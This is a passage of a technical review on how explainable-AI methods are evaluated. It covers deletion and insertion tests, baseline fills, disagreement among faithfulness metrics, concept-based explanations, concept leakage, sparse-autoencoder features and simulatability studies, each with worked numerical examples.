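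The dates don't cleanly separate papers written before foundation models from those written after, either. Kazmierczak and colleagues count the language models BERT and GPT-2 among the first foundation models, and both appeared before 2020, so some of the older papers may have explained models of this kind. The division works better for images, because CLIP appeared after the period Nauta and colleagues covered.

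### Counts for multimodal and language models

Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, counted evaluations in 52 related peer-reviewed studies, published from January 2020 to January 2024, that explain attention-based models. Most of these models combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, or generate sequences. Kibria and colleagues did not set out to include foundation models, so their count does not directly test the 36% figure.

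They found 81 evaluations in the 52 studies:

| Type of evaluation | Number | Share of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Computed metric | 26 | 32% |
| Quantitative study with people | 3 | 4% |
| Did not fit the classification | 5 | 6% |
| Qualitative (the remainder) | 47 | 58% |

Kibria and colleagues report that 40.6% of evaluations used computed metrics, but 26 of 81 is 32.1%. Both percentages are shares of evaluations, whereas the 58% and the 36% are shares of papers or methods. A study that used three computed metrics would count three times in the 26. At most 26 of the 52 studies (50%) could therefore have used a computed metric, and the share is lower if any study used more than one.

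The qualitative evaluations vary in quality. In one study, researchers compared neuroscience findings with explanations of a model that recognises emotions from brain signals. In another, researchers forecasting Thai stock prices listed the ten most positive and ten most negative words without checking them further. A study on assigning medical codes included no evaluation of its explanations.

Human evaluation of the explanations was even rarer than the table suggests. In one of the three studies with people, participants judged the quality of text summaries, and in another they rated a dialogue system's answers. Participants rated explanations only in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is one study in 52, or about 2%, compared with 22% of the papers on new methods in 2014–2020.

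The computed metrics also covered a narrow range. Fifteen of the 26 measured only faithfulness. None of the researchers randomised the model's parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test saliency maps. None of the metrics explicitly measured how different kinds of input work together, although multimodal explanations often need to show this. If someone asks whether a bird in a photograph has a hooked beak, the model has to connect the word "beak" with the right part of the image. Scoring the words and the pixels separately would not show whether it did.

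*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders and the features they extract from language models. It classifies the studies by design, use and application, and warns that its totals don't establish how common a practice is across the field. It doesn't report what share of the studies test their explanations.

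That share can't be calculated from the gaps in the reviewers' records, because "unassessed" means only that the reviewers did not extract the information. A study with that label may contain a thorough evaluation.

Lamsiyah and colleagues' standards of evidence could still support a more useful count than one that only divides papers into those that give examples and those that give numbers. If a researcher claims that a feature represents birds, a few selected texts that activate it are weak evidence by these standards. The evidence is moderate if the label "birds" predicts whether unseen texts will activate the feature. It is stronger if the label also predicts correctly in difficult cases, such as texts about aeroplanes or bats, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

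A count of papers that report any score would miss these differences. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments by Heap and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to language models with randomised parameters. In several settings, the resulting features received overall interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A paper that reports only such a score has a quantitative evaluation, but the score may not show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

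## Saliency maps and other feature attributions

Feature attributions are the easiest explanations to measure, because researchers can remove parts of the input in order of their scores. Many authors still skip the measurement, especially when they apply an existing method to a practical problem. Those who do measure can get different results depending on the metric and its settings.

### The deletion test

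The best-known metric is deletion, which *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) traces to a 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues. The researcher covers the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. If the heatmap is accurate, the output should fall quickly. Plotting the output against the share of pixels covered gives a deletion curve. The score is the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better.

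Suppose a researcher divides a photograph of an albatross into four patches. The classifier's output for "albatross" is 0.90 on the intact photograph. The researcher removes the patches in the explanation's order, then starts again and removes them in a random order:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, explanation's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
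| Output, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Each patch is a quarter of the photograph, so each step adds a quarter of the average of the outputs before and after it:

- Explanation's order: 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.225 + 0.10) ≈ 0.36
- Random order: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.725 + 0.525 + 0.225) ≈ 0.58

The explanation beats this random order because removing its first patch alone lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.50. Its area of 0.36 means little without the comparison, because a fragile classifier might lose its confidence whichever patch was removed first, and then even a useless heatmap would get a small area. A real test would repeat the comparison over many photographs. *EvalAttAI* (2023) uses random noise in place of a heatmap as its baseline, removes pixels in steps of 5%, and tracks the classifier's accuracy over many images.

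The insertion test reverses this procedure by starting with a blank image and restoring the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats deletion, insertion and several similar tests as variations of one idea and argues that they share its flaws.

Deletion measures correctness, the Co-12 name for faithfulness, but its result depends only on the order of the scores. A heatmap that gives the four patches 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the credit could have the same area under the deletion curve as one that divides the credit almost equally.

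### Object masks and randomised models

Localization scores compare a heatmap with a mask, an outline of the object that a person has drawn. Researchers use several versions:

- The pointing game checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, or often just inside a box around it.
- The energy-based pointing game adds up all the scores in the heatmap and reports what share lies inside the mask.
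- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the mask contains and reports what share of them lies inside it. If the mask covers 1,000 pixels and 600 of the heatmap's top 1,000 are inside, the score is 0.60.

These scores measure coherence, so a faithful heatmap of a flawed model can score badly.

Localization comes closer to testing correctness when researchers control where the evidence is. Böhle and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a three-by-three grid and checked whether the explanation for each class highlighted the right cell. The evidence for "albatross" should be in the albatross cell, so a heatmap that highlights the gull next to it is probably wrong.

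The parameter-randomization check by Adebayo and colleagues needs no mask. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random values, and a method fails if its heatmaps barely change. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as randomizing the parameters progressively. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on random labels, which left nothing real to learn about the classes.

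This check also concerns correctness. Failing it is much more informative than passing it, which proves little. A method that turned the parameters into meaningless speckles would pass, because new parameters would produce new speckles.

### Papers that apply an attribution method

A single count of explainable AI papers can mix papers that introduce a method with papers that apply one. Nauta and colleagues calculated their 58% from papers that introduced a method. Mainali and Weber looked mainly at papers that applied one in *What's meant by explainable model* (2023). They had noticed authors calling a model "explainable" simply because they had run a feature-attribution library on it, and wanted to know how often those authors checked the output.

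Most of the papers in the review used SHAP or LIME, the two most popular libraries. LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP divides the model's output among the features according to each one's average contribution.

Mainali and Weber searched Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2022 that contained terms such as "explainable", "interpretability" or "XAI". They wanted application papers, which use a model for a task in some domain, and required a reference to SHAP or LIME. The search found 487 papers, of which 286 were open access and 281 could be downloaded. After reading these in full, they excluded 94, mostly surveys, tutorials and papers that mentioned explainability but used no explanation method. This left 187 papers.

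Their rule for "evaluated" was generous. Any qualitative or quantitative experiment to assess the quality of the explanations was enough, including a case study. Even so, only 35 papers (19%) passed and 152 (81%) did not. The shares below come from the counts in their results table:

| What the paper does | Papers | Evaluated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a new explanation method | 49 | 16 | 33% |
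| Applies SHAP | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| Applies LIME | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Applies a combination of methods | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| All papers that only apply methods | 138 | 19 | 14% |

Authors who proposed a method were more than twice as likely to evaluate it as authors who applied one. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 5 to 33 percentage points, so its direction is clearer than its size. The table's label for the first row is probably right, although the review's text describes the 16 evaluated papers in that row as proposing new *evaluation* methods. Most of the examples the text discusses introduce ways of producing explanations.

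The 14% may overstate the share of papers that checked whether their explanations were correct. The six papers that combined methods and evaluated their explanations did so by comparing one method's explanations with another's, such as SHAP's with LIME's, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Without those six, the share would be 13 of 138, or 9%.

The review also has weaknesses that could make the share too high or too low. The open-access restriction removed 41% of the papers, and Mainali did the full-text review with no reported second reader. The search was designed to find applications, so the 33% for new methods is a poor estimate for new-method papers in general. The search design may also explain why the share is so far below the 58% from Nauta and colleagues despite the looser rule.

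The ratio of papers introducing a method to papers applying one could strongly affect any count of the whole field. If 58% of papers introducing a method evaluated it and 14% of papers applying one did, the overall share would be 25% in a set with three applied papers for every method paper. This is only an illustration, because the two figures were counted under different rules.

### Medical imaging

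Reviews of medical imaging, where heatmaps are common, report similarly low shares. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of 124 studies, counts only 10 (8%) with a formal evaluation using defined metrics. The true number may be lower, because its table of these studies includes a "systematic analysis" that found no standard metrics exist, which sounds more like a survey than a test of an explanation.

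*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* reviews 32 studies of feature attributions for 3D images such as CT scans. Four of them (12.5%) measured the quality of the attribution. The review counts classification accuracy and other measures of predictive performance only if the researchers used them to evaluate the attribution. Of the four studies, one measured localization, two used removal tests, and one mainly checked whether the scores in the heatmap added up to the model's output.

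*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies, and the share that evaluated their explanations depends heavily on what counts as evaluation. Of these studies, 27 (44%) assessed explanations qualitatively, eight (13%) evaluated them quantitatively, and six (10%) compared them with annotated regions such as lesions. None of the eight quantitative evaluations met the review's definition of a formal faithfulness test.

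### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A network needs a complete image, so researchers can't simply delete a pixel. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that any replacement value still affects the network's computations. Painting an albatross's white belly white changes almost nothing, while painting it black changes a lot. When the paper compared heatmaps using both fills, black favoured heatmaps of pixels whose brightness supported the predicted class, and white favoured heatmaps of pixels whose brightness counted against it.

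Picard and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, running the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs and a standard network, ResNet-50. They varied only the fill, trying noise, single values such as zero or the average, and local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, so an author could choose a fill that favours a particular method.

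They also proved that the problem exists for the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take two pixels:

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Change in output if set to zero | Change in output if noise adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Pixel B matters more with a zero fill, because the change equals weight times brightness, while pixel A matters more with added noise, because only the weight counts. In this model, Gradient-Input multiplies weight by brightness, and a plain saliency map shows the weights. Picard and colleagues show that a zero fill makes methods such as Gradient-Input optimal, while uniform noise favours plain saliency maps. Neither method is wrong about the model, but they measure different quantities, and the fill determines which quantity is tested.

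The insertion test's rankings were much more stable across fills. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike normal photographs, because the test starts from an image that is nothing but fill. They argue that the score mostly reflects how quickly a method turns this image into something the network recognises. A method could do this without identifying what mattered in the original photograph.

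A good fill would remove information without making the image look strange to the network, and none of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested did both. With most of them, the network confidently named an object even when the fill covered the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a fill that leaves the network's late internal features at zero. This addresses the right problem, but scores for two networks then no longer come from exactly the same test.

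### When metrics disagree

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of fill. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness.

Their results for Occlusion show how far the metrics can diverge. This method slides a patch across the image and records how much the output drops at each position. On images, it ranked 2nd of the 17 methods on one faithfulness metric and 16th on another. Its rank varied even across three closely related metrics that remove parts in order of importance and measure how the output changes. It ranked 3rd on region perturbation, 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping.

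Klein and colleagues then tested whether the metrics agreed about each method more than random rankings would. For Occlusion and three other methods, they did in only about 27% of cases. For Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, the metrics usually agreed, but most of the faithfulness metrics ranked it among the worst methods on images. The 27% probably exaggerates the disagreement, because each test used at most 11 metrics, and a statistical test with so few rankings will often miss real agreement.

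*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a similar earlier result from Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other and that some depended strongly on settings their inventors had not documented.

Some of this disagreement would remain even if every metric worked perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One metric compares the explanation's scores with the size of the changes in the output. Another keeps only the highlighted part of the input, and the third removes that part.

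An invented case shows how the last two can conflict. Suppose a classifier can recognise an albatross from either its beak or its wings. One heatmap highlights the whole beak, and another highlights half the beak and half the wings:

| Highlighted part | Output, full photograph | Output, highlighted part only | Output, highlighted part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole beak | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
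| Half of each | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A heatmap that highlights only a bird's beak does better when the researcher keeps only the highlighted part, because the beak is enough to identify the bird. It does worse when the researcher removes the beak, because the model can still identify the bird from its wings. The keep-only test fits the claim that a heatmap shows enough evidence for the answer, while the removal test better fits the claim that the answer depended on the highlighted part.

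Shanklin and colleagues conclude that authors should justify their choice of metric by what the explanation claims and how people will use it. This advice is more informative than the common advice to average several metrics, because averaging would hide the reason for the difference in this example. Klein and colleagues partly avoid that problem by reporting how much the rankings vary as well as their average.

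### Whether results carry over to newer models

Someone who applies SHAP could reasonably object that its inventors and many others have already tested it, and that scientists don't prove a standard statistical method again each time they use it. Mainali and Weber reply that the quality of an explanation depends on the application, so each application needs its own evaluation. The two sides disagree partly about whether a method that works on one model also works on another.

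Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and model designs. One exception was the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the later layers of a network. For images, they tested two convolutional designs, which combine information from small neighbouring regions, and one transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another.

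Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. They used the pointing game to rank the methods on each model, then compared the rankings for each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box around the object for 98% of images on ResNet-50, but for only 55% on the newer EfficientViT-B2. A randomly placed point would do better, at about 61%, because the boxes are large and usually central.

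Those boxes also made good results look better than they were. Several scores fell from a perfect 1.00 to roughly 0.5 to 0.6 when Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the heatmap inside the object's exact outline. They fell partly because the first score uses only the heatmap's peak, while the second uses the whole heatmap. On the stricter score, the VarGrad method matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

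The weak correlation is less certain than it seems. Nishankar and colleagues state that they used 1,000 images for every metric, but some of the pointing-game scores appear to come from only 50. All 33 scores reported for three of the models are multiples of 0.02, which would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images. With 50 images, a score could easily be off by 0.10, and errors of that size would change the rankings and lower the correlation. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 is too large for such errors to explain, and it also appears on the stricter score, which fell from 0.58 on ResNet-50 to 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2.

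Nishankar and colleagues' faithfulness results also illustrate the effect of settings. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes more when the removed pixels have higher attribution scores. It found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). But each set contained only 224 of about 50,000 pixels, and removing so few may barely affect the output. They also used 20 sets per image instead of the software's default of 100. They limit their conclusion to these settings.

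*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested five attribution methods on 11 models with about 7 million to 303 million parameters. The images came from two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, all with masks. The largest model had the best localization score in 11 of 90 comparisons between models of different sizes. A smaller model did at least as well in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Pretraining also had no consistent effect. Pretrained models scored higher in 15 of 60 comparisons, models trained from scratch did at least as well in 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference.

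The scores were low throughout. A random heatmap's expected relevance rank accuracy equals the share of the image that the mask covers, so chance gives a baseline:

| Images | Average share covered by the mask | Range of relevance rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Pet photographs | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.01 | 0.01–0.03 |

Some heatmaps for pet photographs were no better than chance, although nearly all the classifiers labeled those photographs almost perfectly. For collapsed lungs, every combination of model and method scored close to zero. These scores don't distinguish problems with the heatmaps from problems with the models.

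Cedro and Chlebus also ran a version of the randomization check on the pet photographs. They randomized ten layers of each network and found that the heatmaps changed moderately to strongly, so the heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned. A paper could truthfully report only this encouraging result or only the poor localization scores.

Klein and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest. The clearest failure in the newer benchmark, by Nishankar and colleagues, is Grad-CAM's, and Klein and colleagues had already identified its family of methods as an exception. Klein and colleagues also left out localization, on which Nishankar and colleagues base their correlation. Earlier tests of a method are therefore useful evidence about how it works on familiar kinds of model, but much weaker evidence about how it works on new designs.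 People also use SHAP on tabular data such as patient records, which neither benchmark covers.

Checking the quality of feature attributions usually takes little compute. A deletion test with 20 steps needs 21 runs of the model per image. Researchers could repeat the test with two or three different fills for the deleted pixels and publish all the results, so that readers can see whether the method's ranking depends on the fill.

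## Concept-based explanations

A heatmap scores pixels, which are known to be the network's input. An explanation such as "albatross, because of the hooked beak" relies on three further assumptions: that the network represents hooked beaks, that its output depends on them, and that people see hooked beaks in the images meant to show the concept. Any of these may be wrong, so researchers have three things to measure, and a paper can measure one of them well while ignoring the others.

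### Forty methods from 2017 to 2023

Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed concept-based methods published between 2017 and July 2023. They searched five digital libraries with terms such as "concept-based" and "prototype", and kept peer-reviewed papers from leading AI conferences and journals, as well as influential papers cited by those papers. They screened titles and abstracts, read the shortlisted papers in full and agreed on a final list, but they don't report how many papers each step removed.

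They divide the methods into nine categories. The first three are post-hoc, and the other six are explainable by design, which here means that the network contains a layer of concepts.

| Category | How it works | Methods | With a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc** | | | |
| Class-concept relationship | Tests how labelled concepts affect a class | 5 | 2 |
| Node-concept association | Matches labelled concepts to units in the network | 4 | 2 |
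| Unsupervised | Finds recurring patterns without concept labels | 7 | 4 |
| **Explainable by design** | | | |
| Joint training | Learns labelled concepts and the task together | 5 | 1 |
| Concept instillation | Adds concepts to a trained network | 4 | 0 |
| Unsupervised concept basis | Learns its own concepts during training | 4 | 2 |
| Prototypes | Compares the input with typical training examples or parts of them | 6 | 2 |
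| Hybrid | Combines labelled concepts with learned ones | 3 | 0 |
| Generative | Gets concept descriptions from a language model | 2 | 1 |

Poeta and colleagues do not count how many methods came with an evaluation, but their tables make a count possible. One pair of tables records whether each method had a user study. The same tables have a "new metric" column, which only shows whether a paper introduced a metric (9 of the 40 did). An appendix lists the metrics that researchers used and cites the methods for each. Combining these sources gives the following:

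| Evidence | Post-hoc (16) | By design (24) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User study | 8 (50%) | 6 (25%) | 14 (35%) |
| Metric listed in the appendix | 13 (81%) | 12 (50%) | 25 (63%) |
| Neither | 1 (6%) | 8 (33%) | 9 (23%) |

The count in the middle row is too high, because some of the listed metrics are the explanation's own output. For example, the T-CAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which strengthening a concept would raise the output for that class. If strengthening "hooked beak" would raise the albatross output for 80 of 100 albatross photographs, the concept scores 0.80. That score is the explanation, and someone still has to check whether it is right. Without importance scores like this one, only 15 of the 40 methods (38%) have a listed metric, and 17 (43%) have neither a metric nor a user study.

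But the appendix also leaves out measurements that Poeta and colleagues describe elsewhere. They mention a user study of one generative model, the Label-free CBM, although their table marks it as having none. They also describe tests of whether SENN, a self-explaining network, gives faithful and stable explanations. With these and similar cases included, the number of methods with no evaluation falls to eight (20%), seven of which are explainable by design.

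Between 20% and 43% of the methods appear to have no evaluation of their explanations, depending on the rule. Models that are explainable by design do worse under every rule, but the numbers are small. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gap in user studies would run from about −5 to 55 points.

The set is also unlikely to be typical of the field, since Poeta and colleagues looked for influential papers and work in leading venues. The tables that describe how the methods work list 42 entries. Three of these are missing from the tables used here, which include one early study that the others omit.

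### Whether the network represents the concept

The usual measurement is concept prediction accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model gets right. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts directly, but for an ordinary network, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. Poeta and colleagues cite an experiment on the CUB bird photographs in which probes reached 91% accuracy and a model trained to predict the concepts reached 97%. They conclude that the ordinary network had learned many of the concepts without being trained to.

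These percentages can be misleading when a concept is rare. If only 10% of photographs show a hooked beak, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore report the AUC, the probability that a random photograph with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however rare the concept is.

The labels can also be misleading. Researchers often give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. With 100 attributes, labelling CUB's 200 species takes 20,000 labels, compared with nearly 1.2 million for labelling its 11,788 photographs individually. But a photograph of an albatross with its head tucked under its wing is then labelled as showing a hooked beak. A model could match every concept label by recognising the species, without using the beak.

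A further problem with post-hoc methods is that their explanations depend on the choice of probe dataset, a set of images with concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets. For 60 of the 123 neurons they compared, one method gave very different labels depending on the dataset. It labeled one neuron "pool table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second.

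They found the same problem with T-CAV, which represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Across 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The probes predicted the concepts well, with a mean AUC above 85%, but this did not guarantee a stable explanation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that a concept should be easier to learn than the class it explains. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathtubs poorly probably does not identify bathrooms by finding the bathtub. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because they measured how learnable the concepts were using features from a different network, which may account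 for some of the difficulty.

### Whether the concept affects the output

A network can represent a concept without using it. Completeness measures how much of the model's performance survives when a classifier sees only the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2020, rescale it so that chance gives 0 and the full model gives 1:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy)

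Suppose a model classifies birds into 200 species with 85% accuracy, and a classifier using only the model's concept scores reaches 68%. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so completeness is (0.68 − 0.005) ÷ (0.85 − 0.005), or about 0.80.

A high completeness score shows that the concepts together carry enough information to predict the species, but not that each concept matters or means what its name suggests. One could mix the network's internal values in a reversible way, call each mixture a concept, and get a completeness of 1 from concepts that nobody could interpret.

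To test a single concept, researchers change it and watch the output. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define faithfulness in this way. Write the network's internal activity as a list of numbers *h* and the concept's direction as *v*. The concept's strength is *v·h*, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The smallest change that removes the concept is

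*h′* = *h* − (*v·h* ÷ *v·v*) *v*

For example, if *h* = (3, 1) and *v* = (1, 1), the concept's strength is 4 and *v·v* is 2. Subtracting (4/2) × (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), in which the concept's strength is 0. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered values. If the output barely changes, the concept had little effect on it.

Li and colleagues combined two ways of changing a concept (removing it or strengthening it very slightly) with four ways of measuring the change in output. They dropped one of the eight combinations because it was too slow to compute. They then tested whether the remaining measures gave consistent results when repeated, and rejected the one that combined slight strengthening with the change in the model's training loss. A measure can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, but researchers rarely report even the consistency of their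 metrics.

### Whether people recognise the concept

In intruder detection, a common test, researchers show people several images that supposedly share a concept and one that doesn't, and ask them to find the odd one out. With six images, guessing succeeds one time in six. In a naming task, participants write a label for the concept, and researchers check whether others can match that label to the right images.

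These tasks test concepts one at a time. Simulatability tests whether the whole explanation helps someone anticipate the model:

simulatability = outputs predicted correctly ÷ outputs the person tried to predict

People see explanations only while they study the examples, not while they predict, and researchers compare their score with that of a baseline group.

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such tests with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to find the relevant concepts in each image, and the share they recognised fell from 71.7% with eight concepts to 56.8% with 32. Existing explanations can be even longer. One example in the paper uses scores for 37 concepts to explain why a photograph is classified as a bedroom, subtracting points for a coffee table and adding points for the sky.

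Ramaswamy and colleagues set their upper limit at 32 concepts, partly because most participants wanted no more than that. But participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when there were only eight, so a useful explanation may have to be much shorter.

Concepts also gave little or no advantage over showing similar examples. Participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0% with examples. Individual scores varied so widely that, even if half of the 125 participants had seen each kind of explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 14 percentage points.

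### Task accuracy as a substitute

Papers on concept bottleneck models often emphasise task accuracy, such as the share of birds whose species the model identifies correctly. This is partly because early versions lost accuracy by passing all information through a few concept scores, and researchers then tried to match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Poeta and colleagues' main table of explainable-by-design models likewise records, for 25 of the 26 models, whether accuracy suffers, but it has no column for the quality of the concepts.

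Task accuracy is also easy to measure, because every classification dataset has class labels. Concept labels take more work to collect, and authors who take their concepts from CLIP may have none. Accuracy can also look like evidence that the explanation is good, because a model that correctly computes the species from the concepts seems to need sound concepts. Authors can then claim that the model is interpretable by design.

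The flaw in this argument is leakage, which happens when concept scores carry information beyond the concept. For example, the Laysan albatross and the black-footed albatross both have hooked beaks. Suppose a model gives "hooked beak" a score of 0.97 for every Laysan albatross and 0.88 for every black-footed albatross. Both scores count as "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. The final layer can then separate the species with a threshold of 0.92, so task accuracy is also 100%. But the model cannot be using the score just to represent whether the bird has a hooked beak, because both species have one.

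Poeta and colleagues describe experiments in which Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in concept bottleneck models and in concept whitening, which aligns a network's internal dimensions with concepts. Neither training the concepts before the task nor adding unlabelled dimensions to hold the extra information prevented the leakage.

Some changes that improve task accuracy may weaken the explanation. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a set of numbers instead of one and match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but the individual numbers have no clear meaning. Another design attaches its classifier to the network's general features instead of the concepts. It uses a penalty to keep the classifier's predictions close to predictions made from the concepts, but the classifier's output does not have to depend on the concepts.

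Two simple tests would expose the leakage in the albatross example. The first is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. Both species would then score 1, and the model could only guess between them. The second is an intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with the correct value and checks the output. Setting "hooked beak" to its correct value of 1 for a black-footed albatross would make the model misclassify it as a Laysan.

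The result of an intervention depends on how people make it. Poeta and colleagues note that errors can increase when users set concepts they are unsure about to zero. An increase in errors is therefore more informative when users supplied values known to be correct.

### Language models in place of participants

Simulatability studies become expensive when researchers want to compare many methods. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human participants with language models, which tried to predict a classifier's outputs. The classifiers sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. In each test, the language model first read a description of the task and, where applicable, the concepts that mattered for each class. It could then study example texts with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicted the outputs for new texts,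 which came without explanations because an explanation could reveal the answer.

GPT-4o-mini acted as the simulator in 24,560 settings for about $7. Poché and colleagues compared five ways of extracting concepts from a network's internal activity with two baselines, one that gave no explanation and one that used the network's raw neurons as concepts. These are the overall rankings:

| Rank | Source of the concepts | What it does |
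|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative matrix factorization | Breaks activity into parts that only add up and never cancel out |
| 2= | Sparse autoencoder | Learns features of which only a few are active at a time |
| 2= | Independent component analysis | Looks for statistically independent parts |
| 4 | Raw neurons | Uses the network's own units |
| 5 | No explanation | |
| 6 | Principal component analysis | Packs the variation into few dimensions |
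| 7 | Singular value decomposition | Packs the variation into few dimensions, by a closely related method |

Poché and colleagues report that singular value decomposition, at the bottom of the ranking, did worse than giving no explanation, yet scored higher on several existing metrics. Across methods, simulatability tended to rise with faithfulness scores and fall with complexity, but a paper could still report excellent faithfulness for concepts that make the model harder to predict.

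The tests also show how a simulator can succeed without using the explanation. When it could see class names such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, probably because it classified the biographies itself. If the simulator and the classifier are each right 90% of the time on a two-class task and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 82% of texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if the simulator knows nothing about the classifier. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

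Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of tests, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove people would agree. The winning method also works only when a network's internal values are never negative, so they could test it on just two of their five classifiers, both specially trained for the purpose. The results are a good reason to distrust some computed metrics, but anyone using them to choose a method would still need to test it with people.

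### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders make recognition harder to test because they produce thousands of unlabeled features. Researchers often automate the work by having a language model read texts that strongly activate a feature and write a label for it, such as "computer networks". The model then uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature responds to other texts. The closer the predictions are to the real responses, the higher the feature's score.

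Li and colleagues rejected this type of score because it was unreliable in their repeat tests. The language model wrote each label from very few texts, four in one well-known pipeline, so a different sample of texts could produce a different label. They prefer measures of whether the words that activate a feature have similar meanings, which can draw on more than 2,000 samples. They report that these measures correlate highly with human ratings, though they rejected two that rely on how often words occur together. Similar meanings are only a proxy, and they suggest using these measures to filter features when there are too many for people to judge.

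Even a reliable score could be misleading, since Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised language models can score about as well as features from trained ones. ConSim is more encouraging about sparse autoencoders, whose features ranked above raw neurons overall, but raw neurons ranked higher with two of the three simulators in the smaller comparison. Poché and colleagues used an older autoencoder design and think they probably underestimated the method.

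Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested such features with people, analysing 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image models, two that had learned from labelled images and four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on the model, so the test links participants' recognition of features to the classifier's output.

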